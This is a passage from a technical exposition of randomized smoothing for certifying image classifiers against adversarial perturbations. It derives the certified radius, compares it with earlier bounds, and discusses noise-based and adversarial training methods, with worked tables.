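exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

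This ratio depends only on δ·(z − x), or in other words on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is small for points on the far side of x from x + δ, and it grows steadily in the direction of δ. To lose as many votes as possible, f should therefore return A on the points with the smallest ratios, up to a total probability of p_A. These points form a half-space H, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

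δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A).

H has probability p_A in the first cloud, because δ·ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, so it is at most σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A) with probability p_A.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, confirms that no other set does worse. The argument is short:

1. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. The ratio is at most t inside H and more than t outside it.
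2. Let S be any other set with a probability of at least p_A in the first cloud. In that cloud, the part of S outside H has at least as much probability as the part of H outside S.
3. Moving to the second cloud multiplies the probability of the first part by at least t and that of the second part by at most t. S therefore has at least as much probability as H in the second cloud too.

It remains to compute the probability of H in the second cloud. A point there is x + δ + ε, so δ·(z − x) equals ‖δ‖² + δ·ε. This is at most σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A) with probability

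Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A keeps its majority if this is more than one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, the condition is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > 0, or

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Only the length of δ appears in this condition, so the result holds in every direction at once.

The table compares the worst case with two other functions that have the same p_A of 90%. The noise level is 0.5 and δ has length 0.5. Positions are distances from x in the direction of δ.

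| Where f returns A | Share of A at x | Share of A at x + δ |
|---|---|---|
| everywhere up to 0.64 | 90% | 61% |
| from −0.82 to 0.82 | 90% | 74% |
| everywhere from −0.64 | 90% | 99% |

The first row is the half-space H. We cannot tell from a 90% vote share at x which row applies, so the theorem's guarantee has to be based on the first. A keeps its majority even in that row, because the perturbation has size 0.5, which is less than the certified radius of 0.64.

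With more than two classes, the same argument applies once to A and once to each rival. The share of A at x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the share of any rival is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A is guaranteed to keep the largest share as long as the lower bound for A exceeds the upper bound for its rivals. Solving that inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the two-probability formula.

### Worked radii

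At a noise level of 0.5, the simpler formula gives these radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 1.86 |

Each additional nine in p_A (0.9, 0.99, 0.999) adds less to the radius than the one before. A radius of 2 requires a p_A of about 0.99997, so f could give a different answer on only about three noisy copies in 100,000. The radius becomes infinite only if p_A is 1. Because Gaussian noise can reach every point, f would then have to return A almost everywhere.

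For a fixed p_A, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise usually makes images harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

Using p_B as well can help a lot when the remaining votes are spread over several classes:

| p_A | p_B | R from both | R from p_A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

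In the first row, A wins the vote without a majority, so only the two-probability formula gives a certificate. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this formula is especially useful at high noise levels, where votes are more scattered. Cohen and colleagues used p_A alone in their experiments because they found that the remaining votes tended to go to a single runner-up rather than spread evenly over the other classes. In that case, the simpler formula gives a radius that is only slightly smaller.

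These radii are much smaller than the typical length of a noise vector, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5. But nearly all of that length lies in directions perpendicular to δ, which don't affect the worst case. Along any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the proof depends on the ratio of δ's length to this number.

The number of input values does not appear in the formula. An l2 length of 1 is a smaller change per pixel in a large image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that large images also tolerate more noise. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on small images at noise level σ. For images with twice the height and width, a new base classifier can average each two-by-two block of pixels and then apply the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier gets the same vote shares at noise level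 2σ, and its certified radius is twice as large.

This exactly offsets the effect of the extra pixels. Changing every value by a fixed amount produces a perturbation twice as long on the larger image, because that image has four times as many values. The guarantee against such a change is therefore as strong as before.

### In what sense the bound is tight

No radius larger than R follows from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every δ longer than R, some function f has exactly these probabilities at x, but its smoothed classifier g does not return A at x + δ. This f returns A on the half-space from the proof, B on a second half-space at the opposite end, and other classes in between. Since δ can point in any direction, the perturbations for which p_A and p_B alone guarantee that g returns A form exactly an l2 ball. Gaussian noise is therefore a natural match for l2 guarantees.

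For a linear classifier with two classes, R is also the true robust radius. The noise changes the score w·x + b by w·ε, which is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The share of the winning class is therefore

p_A = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)),

and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the boundary. The noise is symmetric, so g and f return the same class everywhere.

In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the distance to the boundary was 4. At σ = 2, p_A is Φ(2), or about 0.977, and R is 2 × 2 = 4. At σ = 4, p_A is Φ(1), or about 0.841, and R is 4 × 1 = 4. The higher noise level lowers p_A by just enough to leave the radius unchanged.

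For other functions, R is only a lower bound, and it can be far below the true radius. Suppose x is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, f returns A on 54.9% of the noisy copies, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.549), or 0.12. But noisy copies are most likely to fall between −0.6 and 0.6 when x = 0, so moving x in either direction only increases the share of A. Therefore g returns A everywhere, and its true robust radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues used examples of this kind to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the true radius is infinite.

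The theorem's bound is therefore tight over all functions with the given vote shares, but the smoothed version of a particular network may be robust at a larger radius. A trained network is unlikely to have a flat boundary exactly perpendicular to the worst perturbation, and the vote shares contain no information about the boundary's shape.

### Two earlier bounds

The construction predates the paper by Cohen and colleagues. They cite two defences from 2017 and 2018 that used similar techniques without any guarantee, and two works from 2018 that proved smaller radii than theirs for the same kind of classifier.

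Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds randomness to a calculation on a database so that changing one record can alter the probabilities of the results only slightly. The paper's method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and uses noise to limit how far a small change to the pixels can shift the probabilities of the labels.

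Differential privacy describes this limit with two numbers, β and γ. If p is the probability of some result at x and p′ is its probability at x + δ, then

p ≤ e^β p′ + γ and p′ ≤ e^β p + γ.

The first inequality limits how far the share of A can fall, and the second limits how far the share of B can rise. Together they show that A still wins at x + δ if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

By a standard result about Gaussian noise, the two inequalities hold for every perturbation of length up to σβ/√(2 ln(1.25/γ)), provided that β is at most 1. The certified radius is the largest such length for which A is still guaranteed to be the most probable class. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the best choice is β = 1, which allows γ to be about 0.246 and gives a radius of 0.28.

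This was enough for the first certified results on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and certified about 60% accuracy at a radius of 0.1.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii using Rényi divergence, a measure from information theory of how different two distributions are. It comes in different orders, each with a number α, and order 1 is the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof combines three facts:

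1. If the winning class changes, the distribution of the votes must change by at least a certain divergence, which depends on p_A and p_B.
2. Applying a classifier to two noise clouds cannot increase the divergence between them.
3. The divergence between two Gaussian clouds whose centres are δ apart is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

With the same numbers as before, a vote of 99% to 1% must shift to at least an even split before the winner changes. The order-1 divergence between these two votes is 1.61, so the winner cannot change as long as ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below 1.61, which gives a radius of 0.90. Using the best order, about 1.4 here, raises the radius to 0.95.

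| Bound | Main tool | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | differential privacy | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | Rényi divergence | 0.95 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Neyman–Pearson lemma | 1.16 |

All three radii apply to the same smoothed classifier with the same vote shares, so they differ only because of the proofs. The first two proofs lose information because they summarise the difference between the clouds in one or two numbers. The third finds the exact worst case. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that Cohen and colleagues' bound is tighter in the l2 norm.

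Differential privacy can give a tight bound. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives the standard smoothing radius from a newer form of differential privacy, which replaces β and γ with a curve. The curve shows how well any statistical test could tell the two clouds apart, which is also what the Neyman–Pearson lemma describes. The newer form also covers defences with several noisy steps, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, without reducing the radius.

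Cohen and colleagues' bound is still the standard one. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use it as the reference certificate, which they try to approximate with less computation.

### Raising the radius with more information

No larger radius follows from the vote shares alone, so improving the bound for the same g requires more information about f. This information helps if it rules out the worst-case half-space.

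The gradient of the vote share measures how quickly the share of A changes as x begins to move. Of all functions with a given p_A, the half-space has the steepest gradient, so if the measured gradient is less steep, f cannot be that half-space. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses this to certify larger regions without changing the smoothed classifier, and gives ways to estimate the required quantities from samples.

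The most favourable case is a gradient of zero. With two classes, the worst function then returns A between two parallel planes at equal distances from x, as in the second row of the earlier table of three functions. At σ = 0.5 the radii are:

| p_A | R from p_A alone | R if the gradient is also known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

The gain from knowing the gradient is large when the vote is close and small when it is nearly unanimous. In the example where f returns B only between −0.6 and 0.6, the gradient at 0 is zero, and knowing this raises the certified radius from 0.12 to 0.47, though the true radius is infinite. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves upper limits on how much gradient information can add and shows that some functions reach them.

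Another approach, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), defines g with the original noise but also samples f's answers under a second noise distribution. Suppose p_A is 0.9 at σ = 0.5. The worst-case half-space has its boundary 0.64 from x, so at a noise level of 0.25 it would return A on 99.5% of the copies. If f returns A on any other share of them, f is not that half-space, and the method can prove a larger radius. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) develops the theory of using one noise distribution to define the classifier and another to gather information about it.

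A Lipschitz constant for the base network would also increase the radius. The half-space switches abruptly from A to B at its boundary. Suppose instead that f gives a probability for class A with Lipschitz constant L, and that g averages these probabilities instead of counting votes. The probability then needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0, so the worst case is a gradual slope. With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and an average probability of 0.9, this raises the radius from 0.154 to 0.180.

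Delattre and colleagues worked out this bound and found that the gain fades when p_A is close to 1 or the noise level is high. The main difficulty is finding a value of L that is both proved and small. For a 110-layer network trained with noise, they estimated a constant of about 19 near the test images, but the product of the layers' constants was about 10 billion. With the larger figure as L, the slope is nearly a step again, and the radius hardly changes. For LiResNet, which limits its layers by design, the two figures were 4.8 and 6. The improved accuracies they report for LiResNet rely on estimated constants, so they describe the results as approximations, not guarantees.

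### Votes among selected copies

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) also uses extra information to enlarge certificates, but for classifiers that discard some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the network is not confident, and count only the votes from the rest. It does not raise the radius of the ordinary smoothed classifier g.

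Discarding copies makes the standard formula unsafe. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and A wins 90% of the remaining votes, A may have won only 9% of all the copies. The theorem applies to the 9%, because the share of copies the system keeps can change when x moves.

In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system labels a noisy copy 0 if it is below −1 and 1 if it is above 1, and discards the rest. At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting the two labels' shares of these votes into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, which is too large because the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. With the labels' shares of all copies, 18.4% and 13.6%, the two-probability formula gives the true distance, ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1.

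Computing vote shares over all copies is always safe, but the resulting radius can be too small. Khilji and colleagues show that information about the filter can help. If the set of points that the filter keeps is convex, the standard formula is valid for the remaining votes. For some other filters, one can bound how widely the remaining copies spread and use a divergence argument like that of Li and colleagues. In an example with two narrow bands of permitted points, where the true distance was 0.1, this raised the certified radius from 0.041 to 0.095. The older divergence method is therefore still useful for filtered votes, because the worst-case argument behind the tighter bound can fail for them.

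## Why the base network need not be smooth

The robustness guarantee for the smoothed classifier g holds for any base classifier f. Certifying a network directly requires a bound on how much its output can change within some distance. Smoothing needs such a bound only for g, and averaging f over noise provides it even if f is not smooth.

### Averaging limits the slope

Let h be any function that gives each input a value between 0 and 1. For smoothing, h(z) is 1 if f returns class A at z, and 0 otherwise. Let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ. Then ĥ(x) is the share of noisy copies of x on which f returns A. When x moves by δ, this average changes by at most

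‖δ‖ / (σ√(2π)).

The proof has four steps:

1. The average at x weights each point by the density of a noise cloud centred on x. Moving from x to x + δ moves the cloud but leaves h alone, so ĥ changes only because the weights change.
2. Some points gain weight and others lose it. Since h lies between 0 and 1, ĥ rises most if h is 1 wherever the weight grows and 0 wherever it shrinks. The rise is then the total weight gained. The largest possible fall is the same size.
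3. The points that gain weight are those closer to x + δ than to x, which form a half-space. The second cloud has probability Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) there and the first has 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)), so the total gain is 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1.
4. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), its value at zero. The gain is therefore at most 2 × ‖δ‖/(2σ) × 1/√(2π), which is the limit above.

At σ = 0.5, for example, two clouds whose centres are 0.1 apart overlap by 92%, so the average of any function h, however erratic, can change by at most 0.08 over that distance. The number of pixels doesn't matter, because the overlap depends only on the ratio of ‖δ‖ to σ.

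The function h can also jump, and it nearly always does, because a classifier's label changes abruptly at a boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier with more than one answer is strictly Lipschitz, though its scores can be. So even if f is a very smooth network, smoothing averages a function that switches between 0 and 1.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a slope limit twice as large, because its proof does not use the fact that h is never negative. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives the smaller limit. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) also derives the smaller limit, but assumes that f has a finite Lipschitz constant. The overlap argument gives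 the same limit without this assumption.

### From the slope to the certified radius

The slope limit already gives a certificate. If the shares of the top two classes are p_A and p_B, the gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/(σ√(2π)), so A keeps winning within a distance of

σ√(π/2) (p_A − p_B).

This radius can never exceed 1.253σ, even if the vote is unanimous, because the calculation uses the steepest possible slope all the way from x to x + δ. The function ĥ can be that steep only where the vote is evenly split.

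To find the limit for other vote shares, take a unit vector u and consider the slope of ĥ in that direction, which is the average of h(x + ε)(u·ε), divided by σ². Among all functions h with average p, the slope is largest if h is 1 on the points farthest in the direction of u and 0 elsewhere. This is the same kind of half-space as in the proof of the certified radius, and its slope is

φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ,

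where φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at t. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two cancels φ, so the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is never more than 1/σ. In other words, Φ⁻¹ of the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

This proof is by Salman and colleagues. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved the same result independently in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. They treated a value such as h(z) = 0.3 as the probability that a coin lands heads, then applied the half-space lemma of Cohen and colleagues. They used the result to certify rankings of the pixels that matter most to a network's prediction.

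When x moves by δ, Φ⁻¹ of A's share falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of any rival's share rises by at most the same amount. A therefore still wins if 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). This is the condition ‖δ‖ < R, where R is the certified radius in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

The table compares the two certificates for two classes at σ = 0.5.

| p_A | Steepest possible slope at x | Radius from the fixed slope | Radius from Φ⁻¹ |
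|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

The certificates nearly agree when the vote is close. When the vote is almost unanimous, A's share can fall only slowly at first, and only the second certificate reflects this.

The smoothed classifier therefore has a built-in Lipschitz bound, like a network with orthogonal layers. But its constant, 1/σ, depends only on the noise level the user chooses, not on the weights.

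### A fragile classifier with a robust vote

The robustness of f matters little, as an extreme example shows. Suppose f depends only on an input's position along one fixed direction. Along that direction it repeats with a short period T, returning B on a stripe that fills a tenth of each period and A everywhere else. The robust radius of f at an input labelled A is at most 0.45T, half the gap between two stripes, so it goes to zero as T does.

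The noise is much wider than a period, so about a tenth of the noisy copies land on stripes, wherever x is. At σ = 0.5 the results are:

| Period T | Largest robust radius of f at A | p_A | Certified radius of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.899 to 0.901 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.900 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.900 | 0.64 |

The certified radius stays near 1.28σ however thin the stripes become. The true robust radius of g is infinite, because A gets about 90% of the vote at every input, including those on a stripe, where f returns B.

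For T = 0.01, no sound method can certify f at A beyond a distance of 0.0045, because f's answer changes at that distance. The guarantee for g is more than 140 times larger because the stripes, although close to every input, contain only a tenth of the noisy copies.

Not every fragile classifier gains this much. With a single flat boundary, as in the earlier linear example, smoothing leaves the radius unchanged. Smoothing helps when few noisy copies of x land in nearby regions of another class, but when a flat boundary is close to x, nearly half of the copies land on the other side.

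### A robust classifier with a wrong vote

A robust f is not sufficient either. Suppose f returns the correct label, A, for an ImageNet photograph and every point within a distance of 10 of it, but returns B at every point farther away. That radius is very large compared with the radii near 1 in ImageNet benchmarks.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the length of the noise vector is about σ√150,528, or 388σ. At σ = 0.5 this is about 194, and it varies by only about 0.35 from one noise vector to the next. Almost every noisy copy lands far outside the ball, where f returns B, so g mislabels the photograph. Because the vote for B is nearly unanimous, g also gets a large certified radius for this wrong answer.

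Much smaller noise levels also shrink the region where g returns A:

| Noise level σ | Typical noise length | Radius of the region where g returns A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.02 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.025 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.026 | 10.1 | none |

The region disappears almost immediately once the typical noise length exceeds 10. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) study this shrinking more generally in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, for bounded regions and some unbounded ones.

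They also smoothed ordinary networks trained without noise. On ImageNet, the median class's accuracy fell from 78% without noise to 10% at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero for more than three quarters of the classes but 98% for one, which suggests that the smoothed classifier gave most images the same label. These networks were not robust before smoothing, so the results show only that accuracy on clean images is not enough.

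Salman and colleagues trained base networks with standard adversarial training, with and without added noise, and then smoothed them. The training made the base networks harder to attack, but after smoothing, both versions had noticeably lower certified accuracy than networks trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

### What smoothing avoids proving

A certificate for f has to rule out every adversarial example within the radius, because a single one would make it false. This is why exact verifiers split neurons into cases and why interval and Lipschitz methods bound how far each layer's output can move. A certificate for g does not need to rule out any particular adversarial example for f, because a single point has zero probability under Gaussian noise and a region affects g only in proportion to the probability that the noise lands in it.

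The proof must still cover the worst case, since the perturbation δ may be anything up to the certified radius. It does this by comparing two Gaussian distributions, whose densities are known exactly. It requires no information about f's weights, the arrangement of its layers or where its decision boundary lies. Cohen and colleagues consider this crucial because it is unclear which assumptions about good behaviour, if any, modern deep networks satisfy.

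The calculation uses only the network's vote shares, which anyone who can run the network can estimate by sampling. The method therefore estimates how common bad points are instead of searching for one.

The certificate covers only g. In the striped example with T = 0.01, g has a certified radius of 0.64 at an input where an attacker can change f's answer by moving the input less than 0.005. If a company certifies g but runs f once on each clean image to save time, the guarantee does not apply to f's answers. Running f on one noisy copy does not help either, because f then gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time even without an attack.

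Cohen and colleagues mention earlier proposals to use a network's accuracy under random noise as an indicator of its robustness to attacks. The striped classifier shows that this indicator can fail badly. Smoothing also relies on the network's accuracy under noise, but its proof of robustness applies to a new classifier built from the network.

### Whether a smoother base network helps

One might object that smoothness of f must still be useful. It does rule out the worst-case half-space if g averages class probabilities with a Lipschitz constant of L instead of counting votes. The average is then steepest for a ramp centred on x that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L. Its slope is L times the probability that the noise lands on the ramp:

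L (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

This is equivalent to the formula in the 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues. Chen and colleagues thought that a closed formula was infeasible, but it follows directly once the ramp is centred. At σ = 0.5 it gives these limits:

| Lipschitz constant L | Steepest slope of the average |
|---|---|
| no limit | 0.798 |
| 19 | 0.798 |
| 4.8 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.766 |
| 0.8 | 0.631 |
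| 0.2 | 0.200 |

Smoothness of f makes almost no difference until L is close to the limit that the noise already imposes. Combining the two limits helps most when they are equal, which is at L = 0.798 here. It then reduces the slope by 21% and enlarges the certificate from a fixed slope by about 26%. When L is much smaller, the noise barely improves on the network's own Lipschitz bound.

The value 19 is the earlier estimate for a 110-layer network, and 4.8 is the one for LiResNet. By this measure, even LiResNet gains less than 1%.

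In the 2023 paper, Delattre and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with a small network whose Lipschitz constant was at most 5. They chose the noise level to suit the combined method and compared certified accuracies:

| Certificate | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound alone | 40.0% | 27.2% | 9.2% |
| Smoothing alone | 47.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% |

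All three rows use a fixed slope, so the gain, though it looks large, is measured without the benefit that the Φ⁻¹ formula gives smoothing. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 61% at radius 0.25 and 43% at radius 0.5 with that formula and much larger networks that had no Lipschitz limit. The experiment shows that the two bounds can work together, but not that limiting the base network is the best way to get large certificates.

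A smoother network can also make sampling more efficient. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of its class probability under noise is at most σ²L². Suppose the average probability is 0.9 at σ = 0.5, and we estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies of the input, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. The certified radius is about 0.61 if each copy gives an all-or-nothing vote (standard deviation 0.3), and about 0.63 if each gives a probability and these have a standard deviation of 0.05. With unlimited samples it would be 0.64 in both cases, so the improvement here is small.

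Delattre and colleagues used this effect without changing the base network. For each image, their method chooses how to turn the network's scores into probabilities, balancing low variance against a clear lead for the top-scoring class. For a strong existing ImageNet classifier, the method raised certified accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8% at radius 0.5 and from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1.

Smoothing may give much better certificates even to a base classifier with a proved Lipschitz bound. Chen and colleagues studied classifiers built from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. Such a classifier picks the class for which the model removes noise from the image most accurately. They proved a Lipschitz bound for it, but the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.156, and the bound could never certify a radius above 0.39. After they adapted the classifier to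 noisy images and smoothed it, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 70.7%.

Smoothness and good vote shares often occur together. In a 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues estimated how fast the output of the 110-layer network could change near CIFAR-10 images. The estimate was 235 after ordinary training, 19 after training with noise at σ = 0.5, and 3.8 at σ = 1, even though the product of the layers' constants stayed enormous. Learning to classify noisy copies of images made the networks smoother near the real images, but the smoothing guarantee depends only on how well they classify the noisy copies.

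## Training the base network to classify noisy inputs

The base network f must be accurate under noise, though it need not be smooth. The simpler formula certifies a radius r at an image only if f returns the correct label on at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies, where σ is the noise level. This share is 97.7% for r = 2σ and 99.87% for r = 3σ.

Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps out of 255, and normal training sets contain no images like this. Cohen and colleagues explain that because images have so many dimensions, almost no noisy copy lies close to the original, so a network trained only on clean images may not label the copies correctly. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. The smoothed classifier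 labeled only 12% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%.

### Adding noise to the training images

The simplest remedy is to train f on noisy images. Each training step adds fresh Gaussian noise to an image, keeps the image's label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Training this way involves no attack and no bound on the network's layers, so a step takes about as long as in normal training.

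Cohen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using this loss. Ideally, training would maximise the sum over the training images of

log P(f(x + ε) = c),

where c is the correct label of x. This probability is an average of ones and zeros, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They therefore replace each one or zero with q(x + ε), the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality

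log(average of q) ≥ average of log q.

The right-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on noisy images, so reducing that loss raises a lower bound on the left-hand side, which approximates the ideal objective.

The base classifier f should be trained at the same noise level σ that the smoothed classifier uses. When Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothed classifier's σ at 0.5, certified accuracy was highest with f also trained at 0.5, out of the levels they tried. Training with too little noise seemed to reduce certified accuracy more than training with too much.

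### The founding experiment

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on full-resolution ImageNet at three noise levels and certified each smoothed classifier on 500 test images. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its vote share, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. The table shows the best noise level for each radius, and its last column gives the vote share needed to certify that radius.

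| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Required vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 44% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% | 99.87% |

The clean accuracy is that of g, not f. The paper's summary table lists a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2, but its detailed results show that the classifier with that clean accuracy had a certified accuracy of zero at this radius. The classifier that reached 19% certified accuracy there had a clean accuracy of 44%.

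With only 500 test images, these percentages could be off by about four points. They were still far higher than other certified methods had achieved on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with the DeepFool algorithm and found that it was much less robust than the smoothed classifiers.

On CIFAR-10, "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" used a 110-layer network and ran the certification procedure on all 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy fell from 61% at radius 0.25 to 22% at radius 1.

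### The same architecture with and without smoothing

Smoothing might have done well only because it works with larger networks. To check this, Cohen and colleagues compared it with the strongest alternative they had, the 2018 method of Eric Wong and colleagues, which trains a network against a convex relaxation and certifies it with the same relaxation. The largest network Wong's group had released was a small residual network for CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues trained that architecture and their own 110-layer network with noise, then smoothed both.

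The smoothed 110-layer network had higher certified accuracy than Wong's network at every radius and for every setting of Wong's method. The smoothed small network also had higher certified accuracy than Wong's at all but the smallest radii. The 110-layer network's size therefore explains part of its advantage, but smoothing helps even in a small network.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to noise training leaving the base network f free to use all of its weights. Wong's group had reported that their own training regularised networks so strongly that many weights became exactly zero. The comparison does not separate the effect of this restriction from that of looseness in Wong's certificate. Wong's guarantees are also certain, while those for smoothing hold only with high probability.

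Cohen and colleagues also beat the Lipschitz-margin networks of Tsuzuku and colleagues and an early version of CROWN. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the smoothed networks were larger.

### Training on attacks against the smoothed classifier

Noise training improves the vote at the training images themselves. Salman and colleagues tried to improve it at nearby points too, by training on adversarial examples for g. (Adversarial examples for f, as in standard adversarial training, had given worse results.) A training step works as follows:

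1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
2. Search for a perturbation of limited length that most reduces the correct class's probability, averaged over the noisy copies.
3. Add the same noise vectors to the perturbed image, and train f on the resulting images with the original label.

Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack without much success. Their attack maximised the average loss over the noisy copies, while Salman and colleagues maximise the loss of the average probability. The difference matters because g takes a vote. Suppose there are ten noisy copies and two classes, and f initially gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every copy. Compare two perturbations:

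| Effect of the perturbation | Correct votes | Average loss | Loss of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy falls to 0.00001 | 9 of 10 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Six copies fall to 0.4 | 4 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Only the second perturbation changes the outcome of the vote. An attack that maximizes the average loss would produce the first, because one confident mistake raises the average loss more than six narrow ones do.

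Training on the better attack raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. The base architectures and certification procedure were the same, so the gain comes from training. The attack provides no guarantee of robustness, but the certificate is still valid because it relies only on the votes of the finished network.

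Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images further raised the CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.5, to 63%. Allowing larger perturbations during training increased certified accuracy at large radii but reduced it at small ones.

### Maximising the certified radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius directly into the loss. A smoothed classifier fails at a given radius either because its label is wrong or because the label is right but the certificate is too small. MACER has a term for each failure:

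cross-entropy + λ × max(4σ − R, 0).

R is the certified radius, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. In the experiments, this term has no effect once R reaches 4σ, which is 1 when σ = 0.25.

Estimating R from vote counts gives this loss no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually changes no votes. Instead, Zhai and colleagues average the network's class probabilities during training. The function Φ⁻¹ also becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1. Its slope is already about 300 at a probability of 0.999, so an image whose noisy copies are nearly all classified the same way could produce a huge training step. The cut-off at 4σ prevents this by excluding images that already have a large radius.

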